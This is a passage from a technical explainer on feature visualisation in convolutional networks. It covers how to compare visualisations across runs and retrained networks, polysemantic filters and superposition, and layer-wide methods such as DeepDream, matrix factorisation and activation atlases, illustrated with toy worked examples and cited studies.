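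Suppose a researcher generates five images for each of ten filters and computes a similarity s for every pair. There are 100 pairs in which both images belong to the same filter and 1,125 in which they belong to different filters. For filter k, the two averages to compare are

W(k) = mean of s(x, y) over pairs of images x and y of filter k,

B(k) = mean of s(x, z) over images x of filter k and images z of all other filters.

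Suppose images from repeated runs on the same filter have an average similarity of 0.80. If images from different filters average 0.75, most of the 0.80 reflects what all the images have in common. If they average 0.40, the 0.80 is good evidence that the images depend on the filter. When individual scores vary by about 0.10, a gap of 0.05 between the averages is too small to tell reliably whether two images come from the same filter, but a gap of 0.40 is large enough.

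With the same data, one can also check whether each image's closest match among the other 49 comes from the same filter. Four of those 49 do, so a random pick would be right about 8% of the time. A much higher rate would mean that one could identify a filter from its image, at least among the ten tested.

Different filters can also have similar images because they respond to similar things. In the TRIBE study, individual images for the first two visual areas were not always distinguishable, which the study attributes to a known overlap in what those areas respond to. For convolutional filters, one can test whether two filters with similar images also respond to the same photographs. If they don't, the similarity probably comes from the method, or from a pattern the filters share only at extreme activations.

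All of this depends on how one computes s. *CoSy* (2024), which presents a method for evaluating text descriptions of neurons, uses three measures to compare synthetic images with natural ones: cosine similarity, Euclidean distance, and LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network. It uses only the first two to compare synthetic images of the same concept with each other. The aim is a set of images that are similar but vary slightly, which is also a reasonable goal for feature visualisations.

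*Feature Visualization* contains a further measure, which Olah and colleagues used to push images apart. For each pair of channels i and j in a layer, they multiply the two activations at every position and add up the products:

G(i, j) = Σ a(i, x, y) · a(j, x, y).

The resulting table, G, is called a Gram matrix, and the score is the cosine similarity of two such matrices. Because the sum runs over all positions, G shows which channels are active together but not where in the image this happens. The next table uses the brightening and darkening maps to compare two rows with a reference row, 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1. The bar filter's response to the reference row is 1.

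| Row compared with the reference | Pixel correlation | Gram similarity | Bar filter's highest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar, two pixels further right: 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bar one pixel wider: 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 0 |

Pixel correlation gives the wrong order here. The filter responds equally well to the shifted bar, which pixel correlation scores as unrelated, and not at all to the wider bar, which it scores as close. Gram similarity handles the shift correctly but does not detect the change in width. No general measure is certain to detect the differences that affect a particular filter's response, so it helps to report more than one, along with each image's activation. It is also safer to compute Gram matrices in a separate network, because all images of a filter are made to excite it, and this alone would raise their similarity in the filter's own layer.

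### Finding the same filter in a retrained network

A filter's number is only its place in the stack of channels. In the small network, one could swap the brightening and darkening filters, swap the bar filter's weights to match, and get exactly the same output. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, point out that this holds for every layer. Their first layer has 96 channels, which can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁰ equivalent orders, and there is no reason to expect training from a new random start to produce the same order again. Channel 17 in one network therefore has no special relation to channel 17 in another, and comparing their images would not show whether the visualisations are reliable.

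Li and colleagues instead matched filters by their behaviour. They trained four networks based on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, from different random starts, and all four reached an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. They then ran the same validation photographs through the networks and computed, for filter i in one network and filter j in the same layer of another,

c(i, j) = E[(Xi − μi)(Yj − μj)] / (σi σj),

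where X and Y are the two filters' activations over all images and positions, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and E is the average. A value near 1 means that the two filters rise and fall together.

The correlations can then be used to pair filters across the two networks. Semi-matching pairs each filter with the one it correlates with most, and several filters can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses every filter once and maximises the total correlation. In an invented example, filter A1 correlates 0.9 with B1 and 0.2 with B2, while A2 correlates 0.8 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Semi-matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for an average of 0.6. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens in real networks when, for example, one network uses six filters to represent faces and another uses five, leaving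 the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

Even with semi-matching, the best pairs of filters in their first layer had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. They concluded that networks share a core set of features but that some filters are specific to one network. Average agreement was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth.

Later work refined the procedure for matching filters between networks. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) chooses the pairs on one set of images and scores them on another, so that chance matches don't inflate the result. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes that the score from semi-matching can depend on the order of the two networks. Its own extension of one-to-one matching avoids this problem. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that researchers can also match filters by their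 weights, without using images.

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared networks of the same architecture trained from different random starts, using two ResNets and two VGGs. It matched channels one to one using the activation at the centre of each map. Across the four architectures, the average correlation between matched channels was 0.20 to 0.29 in the worst layer and 0.72 to 0.80 in the best. Agreement declined with depth.

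Randomly rotating one network's channels tests whether individual channels matter. The rotation replaces each channel with a mixture of channels but preserves the overall geometry of the responses. If training produced arbitrary mixtures anyway, the rotation should not affect the matching scores, but it almost always lowered them. In ResNet-18, the highest score for any layer fell from 0.721 to 0.581. This supports studying single filters, though the weakest layer scored only 0.2, which makes it unlikely that most filters there have a close counterpart.

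Once the filters are matched, their images can be compared against the same kind of baseline as before. Suppose, again with invented figures, that repeated runs for one filter score 0.80 and unrelated filters score 0.40. If matched filters from two networks score 0.78, retraining has barely changed the image. If they score 0.45, an account based on one network's images should not be expected to hold for another.

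Some filters have no good match after retraining, and forcing them into pairs would make the images look less consistent than they are. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, extend the matching so that it can leave such units out. They report that in deep networks, closely matched units have similar maximally exciting images, while unmatched units have dissimilar ones. Images that differ after retraining may therefore reflect real differences between filters more often than faults in the search.

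Filters that match on photographs may not match on synthetic images. When the 2025 study tested its networks on 17 datasets of unusual images, the early layers stayed closely aligned, but the deeper layers diverged in proportion to how far the images departed from the training data. Feature visualisations are very different from the training data, so two deep filters could respond alike to almost every photograph and still have different preferred images. A low similarity between their visualisations would therefore not show that they respond differently to real input.

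## Filters that respond to more than one pattern

Two searches for the same filter can also end in different images because the filter responds to several patterns. These patterns may be variants of a single concept or unrelated. In both cases, ordinary activation maximisation tends to show only one pattern or to combine patterns that never appear together in a photograph.

### Facets and unrelated concepts

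*Feature Visualization* shows a channel of GoogLeNet that responds to several kinds of ball. Another channel in the same network is polysemantic and responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. A reader can infer that a new kind of ball will probably excite the first channel, but can't infer from cats, foxes and cars what else might excite the second.

Whether a unit responds to one concept or several is a matter of judgement. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which is about language models, contrasts a neuron for knives, forks and spoons with one for dice and poetry, but notes that "shared meaning" has no precise definition. Vision networks contain many cases in between. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates one unit near the end of a ResNet-50 into lipstick and boar, which are clearly unrelated, and another into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird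 wings, which could be called two concepts or one texture. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit of the classifier Inception V3 that responds to apples, sports and net-like patterns. The unit looks polysemantic, though two of the three may be related, since sports photographs often contain nets.

### Superposition

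The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has channels. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a paper on splitting mixed units, traces the idea to Elhage and colleagues (2022). Suppose, for example, that a layer has two channels, c1 and c2, but the network needs to record three features: fur, text and wheels. Fur could activate c1, text could activate c2, and a wheel could activate both. Three filters in the next layer can then recover the features.

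| In the image | c1 | c2 | Fur: ReLU(c1 − c2) | Text: ReLU(c2 − c1) | Wheel: ReLU(c1 + c2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme fails when fur and text appear in the same place, because the next layer then registers a wheel instead of fur and text. Superposition therefore causes the fewest errors when the features rarely occur together. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives a beak and a car mirror as an example of such features.

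Channel c1 responds equally to fur and wheels, so an accurate visualisation of it must show both. The network can still distinguish them because channel c2 responds to wheels but not to fur. Someone who saw only the visualisation of c1 might wrongly conclude that the network treats fur and wheels as similar.

A mixed channel could have a cause other than superposition. Hesse and colleagues mention that the network may have no reason to line up its features with individual channels. A layer with enough channels to represent fur and wheels separately could still store their sum in one channel and their difference in another. The rotation experiments described earlier are evidence against this as a general explanation, since replacing channels with arbitrary mixtures lowered the agreement between networks, but they don't rule it out for particular filters.

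### Two units that photographs cannot distinguish

Two toy units show that a feature visualisation depends on how the unit combines patterns. Let a and b be the strengths of two patterns in an image, each between 0 and 1. The max unit computes max(3a, 2b), and the sum unit computes ReLU(3a + 2b).

| Unit | Only a, at full strength | Only b, at full strength | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max unit | 3 | 2 | 3 |
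| Sum unit | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If no photograph contains both patterns, the two units respond identically to every photograph. Activation maximisation nevertheless gives them different images.

The max unit reaches its highest response, 3, with a alone. Whenever 3a is larger than 2b, a small change in b doesn't change the response, so the search leaves b at its starting strength and a regulariser will probably remove it. The finished image doesn't show that the unit also responds to b.

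Some searches do end at b. If a search starts at a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the unit's initial response is 1.2 and comes entirely from b, so the search raises b to 1 and stops at a response of 2. If the starting strengths are independent and uniformly random, a third of all searches end this way. A researcher who keeps only the run with the highest response will discard all of these runs.

For the sum unit, strengthening either pattern always increases the response, so every search ends with both at full strength and a response of 5. Repeated runs all produce the same mixture, but photographs may never contain it. If the patterns must occupy the same pixels, so that a + b cannot exceed 1, the highest response is 3, from a alone, and the visualisation again omits b. Whether a mixed filter produces a blend therefore depends partly on whether its patterns fit side by side in the receptive field.

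Hesse and colleagues describe both outcomes in real networks, and their main example resembles the sum unit. Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to photographs of digital clocks and of cauliflowers. Its visualisation shows cauliflower texture and parts of a clock display together.

### Starting the search from groups of photographs

Because the max unit's image depends on where the search begins, one can uncover b by starting near it. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, the 2016 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, turns this into a procedure, which they tested on a variant of AlexNet:

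1. Collect images that strongly activate the unit. For a hidden unit, these are the top 1,000 of 50,000 validation images, or patches of them if the receptive field is smaller than the image. For an output unit, they are the roughly 1,300 training images of its class.
2. Record how the network represents each image. For a convolutional filter, this means the activations of all channels in its layer at one position, which is 384 numbers in the third layer. For an output unit, it means the 4,096 activations of a fully connected layer.
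3. Compress each record to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map.
4. Divide the map into groups with k-means clustering. The paper mostly uses ten.
5. Take the 15 images nearest the centre of each group and average them pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation once from each average.

Starting the search from an average of photographs that contain b would place it at b. The search would stay there for the max unit but would still move to the blend for the sum unit.

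The output units gave the clearest results, while results for the hidden layers varied with depth. For the "movie theater" unit, separate searches produced images of rows of seats facing a stage, the outside of the building by day, and the outside at night. For the "bell pepper" unit, they produced images of single red peppers, groups of yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant.

| Layers | Differences between a unit's images |
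|---|---|
| Convolutional layers 1 and 2 | None noticeable |
| Convolutional layers 3 to 5 | Small changes of rotation, pose and colour at first, then larger ones such as the number of objects |
| Hidden fully connected layers 6 and 7 | Often blends of different objects, with similar images from every start |
| Output layer 8 | Distinct forms of one class |

This is evidence that facets exist from the third layer on. It does not show how many filters have them, because the researchers hand-picked the published examples for diversity.

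The blends in layers 6 and 7 are harder to interpret. The visualisation of one unit in layer 6 looked like a turtle wearing goggles. The photographs that activated the unit included turtles and scuba divers, but also sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Starting the visualisation from an average of faces or of vehicles produced nearly the same turtle. The sum unit would behave this way, but so would a unit that detects one simple feature, such as a rounded, goggle-shaped outline, that occurs in all those photographs. The researchers tried two methods for marking the pixels responsible, but neither showed which kind of unit this was.

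Starting from an average also affects the result in ways that have little to do with the unit. The search redraws the main object but tends to keep the starting colours and general layout, so a blue background in one image and a green one in another may come from the photographs. Sometimes the search replaces the starting image entirely. One group of photographs that activated the "ostrich" output consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, yet the search from their average produced ostriches, which the starting image cannot explain.

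A facet can also fail to appear. Searches that began from a stuffed or sliced pepper ended in whole peppers. The paper suggests that the network may never have associated stuffing with peppers, or that more searches may end in whole peppers because they are more common. The image is consistent with both explanations.

The number of images does not indicate the number of facets either, because k-means returns ten groups when set to ten, even if all the photographs show the same thing. The paper leaves finding the true number as an open problem. Later methods still start by grouping photographs. *VITAL*, for example, clusters 1,000 patches before it visualises a mixed unit.

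### Pushing the images apart

Olah and colleagues regard the results of starting from photographs as limited, and propose a way to find several patterns without them. The computer optimises a batch of images together and rewards them for differing from each other. It compares them through the Gram matrices introduced earlier, which record which channels are active together. The diversity term is

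D = − Σₚ Σ_{q≠p} (Gₚ · G_q) / (‖Gₚ‖ ‖G_q‖),

where p and q run over the images in the batch and each G is a Gram matrix written out as one long list. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two images, so D rises as they become less alike. The search maximises the sum of the unit's responses plus βD, where β sets how much diversity counts.

Generating a diverse batch of images changed how Olah and colleagues interpreted one GoogLeNet channel. The ordinary image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The diverse batch included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so they settled on fur texture as a broader interpretation. Photographs mostly supported this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

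The diversity term rewards any difference between images, even differences that don't affect the filter. Suppose an image can also contain a pattern c, which the max unit ignores, and the Gram matrices come from three channels that detect a, b and c at one position. The table compares three batches of two images. The formula counts each pair twice, so the penalty is 2β times the similarity.

| Batch | Sum of responses | Similarity | Score |
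|---|---|---|---|
| a; a | 6 | 1 | 6 − 2β |
| a; a with c | 6 | 0.5 | 6 − β |
| a; b | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With any positive β, adding c scores higher than producing the same image twice, because it makes the images differ without lowering the response. The batch that shows b scores highest only when β exceeds 1. A weak diversity term can therefore introduce an irrelevant pattern and still leave b hidden. Separating a from b takes a much larger β for the sum unit, because two blends have a combined response of 10, while a alone and b alone have a combined response of 5.

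Olah and colleagues report that pushing images to differ from one another can make unrelated features such as eyes appear, and that the differences may be unnatural. For a channel that responds to balls, the method did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls. They note that grouping photographs can separate the patterns more naturally, though it may be less informative about how the network will behave on different data.

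### Telling a second pattern from an artefact

The most direct check is to show the filter the suspected pattern alone on a plain background and measure the response. The max unit gives 2 for b alone and 0 for c alone, so it does respond to b, and c is an artefact. Erasing the pattern from the finished image is less reliable. If the image contains a and b, erasing b leaves the max unit's response at 3, just as erasing c would.

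A filter may respond to an isolated synthetic pattern that does not occur in real images, so the next step is to look for photographs that contain the pattern. The few photographs with the strongest responses are often not enough. If a dataset has 200 photographs with pattern a at full strength and 5,000 with pattern b, the 100 strongest responses of the max unit will all come from a, and the photographs with b will only appear further down the ranking.

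One can also transplant patches between photographs. Gupta and Kumar (2025) did this in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, using ten channels from the last block group of a ResNet-50. The patches that excited each channel most strongly formed clear clusters. Replacing a channel's top patch with another from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range, while a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it. Gupta and Kumar take this as confirmation that the clusters are real features.

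The fall in activation is puzzling, because if both clusters excite the channel, exchanging one for the other should leave the activation fairly high. The second pattern may work only in its original surroundings, or the pasted patch may not have fitted its new position. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that the clusters differ than that each one is sufficient to excite the channel.

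Hesse and colleagues instead examine the filter's inputs. Their method first finds channels that matter for two classes. It then calculates how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the response, by multiplying that channel's activation by the gradient and summing over positions. Averaging these contributions over the photographs of each class gives one list per class. If the two lists, treated as vectors, point in similar directions, the filter probably detects something that the classes share; otherwise, it probably combines separate patterns.

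When a and b reach the sum unit through separate channels, the lists are (3, 0) and (0, 2), and their cosine similarity is 0. A filter that detects the fur of two dog breeds might have lists such as (3, 1) and (2, 1), with a similarity of 0.99. Hesse and colleagues set the threshold for calling a channel polysemantic at 0.5, and the clock and cauliflower channel scored just below it, at 0.47.

They chose the threshold by hand, with some support from WordNet, a database of how words are related. Nearly all pairs of classes that scored below 0.5 had very distant meanings. However, the method measures whether two patterns reach the filter by different routes, and related patterns can do this too. Footballs and golf balls, for example, could easily activate a ball filter through different channels. A low score helps to rule out an artefact, but a person still has to decide whether the patterns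 are facets. Dreyer and colleagues use the same differences in input to split a mixed unit into purer ones, while other methods replace filters with sparse features.

### How common mixed filters are

Estimates of how many neurons respond to more than one pattern vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) cite an earlier finding by Mu and Andreas that 31% of neurons are polysemantic at their highest activations. When they also included weaker activations, they found that about 85% were polysemantic and only about 15% responded to related concepts throughout. Some of the increase may not reflect real second concepts, because at low activations their method often produced labels such as "black or blue or grey". These labels fit almost every image,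 and the researchers regard them as the default for random activity.

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds better tools but no reliable count of the convolutional filters that respond to more than one pattern. Hesse and colleagues test their method on all the channels in one layer that meet their criteria, but don't report how many do. Gupta and Kumar score every channel in the last two block groups of a ResNet-50. For each channel, they take the 50 strongest patches and combine three measures: how well the patches separate into clusters, how well the clusters match class labels, and how clearly a vision-language model can name them. The typical score in the last group is higher than three quarters of the scores in the group before it.

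The paper concludes that polysemanticity increases with depth, which agrees with the growing variety of facets in the 2016 experiments. But deeper filters also respond to more object-like patterns, which are easier to match to class labels and to name, so its polysemanticity score could rise even if the filters did not mix more patterns. The ranking of channels was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.42 between the original ranking from 50 patches and one from 40.

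Their comparison with chance is even harder to accept. They rotated the patches' representations to create data without clusters, but a rotation leaves every distance between patches unchanged, so any clusters should be just as distinct afterwards. Yet they report that the clustering measure perfectly separated real from rotated data in the last group. They also found that most high-scoring channels have two or three clusters, but this is partly because the procedure considers only two to five.

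Bağcı and colleagues come closer to counting the units that respond to more than one pattern, but in a transformer rather than a convolutional network. In one setting, their method split 673 of the 768 units (88%) in one layer of DINOv2, an image model, into two or more parts. This figure depends on the minimum size for a group of similar activations to count as a separate concept, and lowering that minimum produces more parts.

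## Combining the images of many filters in a layer or block

A layer in a large network can have hundreds of filters, so describing the whole layer requires combining their images. Researchers have laid out the separate images in a grid, optimised one image for many channels together, sorted the channels into groups, and mapped the combinations of activations that photographs produce. All four approaches require first choosing what to count as the output of the block.

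### Which activations stand for the block

In a plain stack of layers, the natural choice is the last layer's output. GoogLeNet's blocks are also straightforward, because each runs several convolutions in parallel and joins their channels into one output.

A residual block is harder because it adds its input to the output of its layers. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) writes this as y = x + F(x), where x is the input and F(x) is the output of the block's layers. The skip connection carries x around those layers. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) names three sets of activations. In is what arrives through the skip connection, Pre is the output of the block's layers just before the addition, and Post is the result after the addition and a ReLU.

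A channel can have a different preferred image at each of these points. In this invented example, the channel carries a fur signal into the block, and the block's layers replace it with a wheel signal.

| In the image | In | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fur and wheel | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Activation maximisation produces an image of fur at In and of a wheel at both Pre and Post. Fur is missing from the Post image because adding it doesn't raise the response there, and a regulariser tends to remove it. None of these images shows that the block deletes fur, because the deletion is a negative value at Pre and the method only searches for high values.

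*Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) found channels that behave this way in a real network. In one block, channel 38 overwrites its input, channel 25 passes its input through, and channel 19 mixes the old feature with a new one. For a channel like 25, someone reading the image at Post would credit the block with a pattern that an earlier layer had already detected. In *Visualizing Residual Networks*, Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) concluded from a mostly qualitative comparison that skip connections force layers to refine features, so we should expect some carry-over.

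Pre is therefore better for describing what the block's own filters add, and Post for describing what the next block receives. To see how much of a Post image comes from earlier layers, one can give the network the In image and measure the response at Post. In the example, the response is 0, compared with 5 for the channel's own Post image, so the block has overwritten the channel. For a channel that passes its input through, the two responses would be about equal.

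### A grid of separate images

The simplest way to present a layer is to run a separate search for each channel and show all the resulting images in a grid, as Olah and colleagues did for GoogLeNet. This has the great advantage that nobody chooses which filters to leave out.

However, the grid doesn't show which filters are active together or how the next layer weighs them. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) compare single neurons to the letters of the alphabet. The 26 letters are enough to write any English word, but a learner finds out far more about what English can express by seeing how they combine into words. Most readers also won't study a grid of 500 images carefully, so in practice they look at the most striking ones.

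### One image for many channels

Another option is to run a single search on a score that combines many channels. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) introduced the best-known version, which Google soon released as DeepDream. This method amplifies whatever the chosen layer responds to. Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) contrasts it with showing what individual neurons do.

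Descriptions of the DeepDream score differ. *Feature Visualization* squares the layer's activations, while *Human-aligned Deep Learning* describes a plain sum over rows, columns and channels. To see why this matters, suppose a layer has two filters and three images produce the responses below. The last three columns show the same images with filter 2's weights and bias multiplied by ten.

| Image | Responses | Sum | Sum of squares | Responses after rescaling | Sum | Sum of squares |
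|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | 100 | (10, 0) | 10 | 100 |
| B | (6, 6) | 12 | 72 | (6, 60) | 66 | 3,636 |
| C | (0, 3) | 3 | 9 | (0, 30) | 30 | 900 |

Before the rescaling, the plain sum ranks B highest and the sum of squares ranks A highest, because squaring favours one strong response over two moderate ones. Squaring also changes the search, because the gradient of the sum of squares, 2a₁∇a₁ + 2a₂∇a₂, weights each filter's gradient by its current response. If a photograph starts at (4, 1), filter 1 has four times the weight of filter 2, and the difference between their responses will tend to grow. DeepDream therefore amplifies what the layer already detects in the photograph, and a different photograph can give a very different result.

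The finished image also doesn't show which channels produced the score. A sum of squares of 100 could come from one channel at 10 or from a hundred channels at 1.

The rescaling exposes a more serious problem. Under the plain sum, C loses to A by 3 to 10 at first, but wins by 30 to 10 once filter 2 is ten times larger. Under the sum of squares, the highest-ranked image changes from A to B. Yet the next layer can undo the rescaling completely. For any positive number s,

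ReLU(s·z) = s·ReLU(z),

so filter 2's output is exactly ten times what it was. If every filter in the next layer divides its weight on that channel by ten, the sum it computes stays the same:

w₁a₁ + (w₂/10)(10a₂) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂.

For example, a next-layer filter with weights (1, 2) and no bias gives 10, 18 and 6 for images A, B and C. After the rescaling, its weights are (1, 0.2), and it still gives 10, 18 and 6. The network's output is the same for every possible image, but a search on the layer's combined score can now end at a different image.

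The same trick works in a residual network but takes more changes. Post is the sum of In and Pre, so one has to rescale both, as well as the matching channel in every other block linked to them by the skip connection.

Trained networks are unlikely to contain such extreme imbalances by accident. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages them. But weight decay isn't designed to make activations comparable across filters, so a combined score may still favour some filters for reasons that have little to do with what the network uses. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation over a set of photographs removes the dependence on scale. It also makes a filter that rarely responds count as much as one that responds all the time, which may not be what the researcher wants.

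Single-filter images largely avoid this problem. Multiplying a filter's output by ten doesn't change which image gives the highest response, although it does weaken the regulariser relative to that response.

The effect of scale is easier to follow with just two filters. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimised pairs of neurons and found that adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black and white mosaic. They also interpolated between channels by maximising (1 − t)a₁ + t·a₂ for t between 0 and 1. With the original responses above, image A scores 10(1 − t) and image B always scores 6, so the preferred image changes from A to B at t = 0.4. After the rescaling, it changes at about t = 0.06. The picture halfway between two filters therefore depends on the scale of their activations. Olah and colleagues point out that interpolation covers only a few directions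 at a time, while hundreds interact in a real layer.

Stergiou (2021), in *The Mind's Eye*, uses photographs to decide which channels to combine:

1. Group photographs by their activations in the chosen layer and start each search from the average of a group, as in the 2016 method for finding facets. The average covers the ten photographs nearest the group's centre and gives more weight to the closest ones.
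2. Average their activations in the same way to get a target value tⱼ for each channel j, and keep the k channels with the highest targets.
3. Adjust the image to increase Σ aⱼtⱼ while reducing the distance between the activations aⱼ and their targets, with a small penalty on activity in the previous layer.

The distance term keeps one channel from dominating. If the target is (6, 6), image B matches it exactly and has Σ aⱼtⱼ = 72. A fourth image, D, with responses (20, 0), has a higher sum of 120 even though it doesn't excite the second filter. The total distance from the target is 20 for D and 0 for B, so B does better on the distance term.

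Stergiou calls the method class-agnostic because it needs no class labels, but offers only example pictures as evidence. They show bananas from 50 channels of a ResNet-50, padlocks from 30 channels of a wider network and screws from 100 channels of a third network. In each example, the photographs used to produce the target come from a single class, so some of the resemblance to a screw, for instance, may come from the starting image. Running the search from noise with the same target would show how much the channels contribute. The layers named for the bananas and padlocks are convolutions inside a residual block, so those pictures do not describe the block's output.

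Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, estimate how much each neuron contributed to the predicted class in a single prediction, take the six largest contributors, and search for one image that maximises their unweighted sum. They then give the image back to the classifier. With a ResNet-50, 92% of the images led to the original prediction. With a vision transformer the figure was 11%, but it rose to 99% when the six units were features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder lowered the figure for all three convolutional networks tested.

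The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the six neurons are the ones that raise the score for that class, so an image that excites all of them should make the network predict that class again. The test does confirm that the image excites these neurons together, but it doesn't show what each neuron detects or whether the original photograph contained the pattern in the image.

### Groups of channels

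Matrix factorisation is a compromise between hundreds of separate images and a single combined one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), the longer article behind Google's blog post, uses it to sort a layer's channels into a few groups, each containing channels that tend to be active in the same places.

The activations for one photograph form a table V with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates V as a product WH, where W and H have no negative entries. Each row of H is a group and lists how strongly each channel belongs to it. Each column of W shows where in the photograph that group is active. The next table gives a small invented example with groups P = (2, 1, 0) and Q = (0, 0, 3).

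| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Amount of P | Amount of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Here two groups reproduce three channels exactly. The researcher then runs one search per group, maximising 2a₁ + a₂ for P and a₃ for Q. The result is a picture of each group and a map of where it occurs in the photograph, which is much easier to read than several hundred separate images.

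In a real layer, half a dozen groups can't reproduce several hundred channels exactly, so the factorisation discards whatever doesn't fit, along with any differences between channels in the same group. The groups also depend on the photograph. If channel 1 is active without channel 2 in another photograph, the factorisation may separate them. Factorising many photographs together makes the groups more general, but the researcher still has to decide how many groups to allow.

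Scale also affects factorisation, which usually minimises the squared error. If channel 3 is made ten times larger, the same relative error there counts a hundred times as much. The method also needs non-negative activations, so in a residual block it suits Post but not Pre, where negative values represent what the block removes.

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses a variant of non-negative matrix factorization that allows negative entries in one of the two factors. It reports that certain combinations of neurons recur across features with related meanings. The experiments are on language models and don't test whether convolutional filters combine in the same way.

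### Activation atlases

An activation atlas starts from the combinations of activations that actually occur in photographs. Carter and colleagues built theirs for GoogLeNet as follows:

1. Run one million training photographs through the network and record the activations of all the channels in a layer at one random position per photograph. Each record is a list of perhaps 512 numbers.
2. Use UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to arrange the million records on a flat map with similar ones close together.
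3. Lay a grid over the map and average the records in each cell.
4. Search for an image whose activations point in the same direction as each average, and print it in its cell.

The fourth step needs a modified score. For a target v and an image with activations h, the usual score is the product h · v, which image D can win with 120 even though it ignores one of the two filters. Carter and colleagues multiply the product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v:

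(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ.

With the target (6, 6) and n = 2, image B still scores 72 but D falls to 60.

The finished atlas maps what the layer commonly represents and shows how these features are arranged, which a picture of a single filter could not. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, animal heads gradually give way to fur, then to legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and then to beaches and water.

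However, an atlas doesn't show what any particular filter does. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that it completely loses the compositional structure, meaning how a few hundred channels mix to produce each activation. It also leaves out anything not in the sampled photographs, and it provides no way to match a region in one layer's atlas with a region in another's. Atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare for similar reasons.

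Averaging can create patterns that no photograph produces. If a cell contained the records (10, 0) and (0, 10), the average would be (5, 5), and the picture would show a combination of two things that never occurred together. UMAP is meant to keep such different records apart, but it cannot preserve every distance when it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid can hide important features in the averages and that the map is sensitive to the settings. They also tried averaging within clusters instead of grid cells, but preferred the grid partly because they found its pictures subjectively more interpretable. As with regularisers, choosing a method because its pictures are readable makes them weaker evidence that the layer is readable.

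Carter and colleagues tested some of what the atlas suggested. One region that contributed to "great white shark" looked like both the stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and gums, so they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to great white shark. Across ten such patches and 1,000 photographs for each relevant class, the patch changed the answer to the predicted class in about two out of five cases, and in about half when they could choose the best corner for it. They also pasted in patches of random noise for comparison. These experiments tested predictions about the network's behaviour, which is stronger support than most layer-wide pictures have. However, the patches are selected successes from one network, and they say that not every region yields an effective patch.

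In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists to label atlas images from a network trained on tissue slides. They measured the pathologists' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Images | Task | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
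| Real tissue scans | Nine tissue types | 0.75 |
| Atlas images | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Images optimised for an output class | Nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Atlas images | Coarse cancer groups, smallest set | 0.82 |
| Atlas images | Fine cancer types, largest set | 0.11 |

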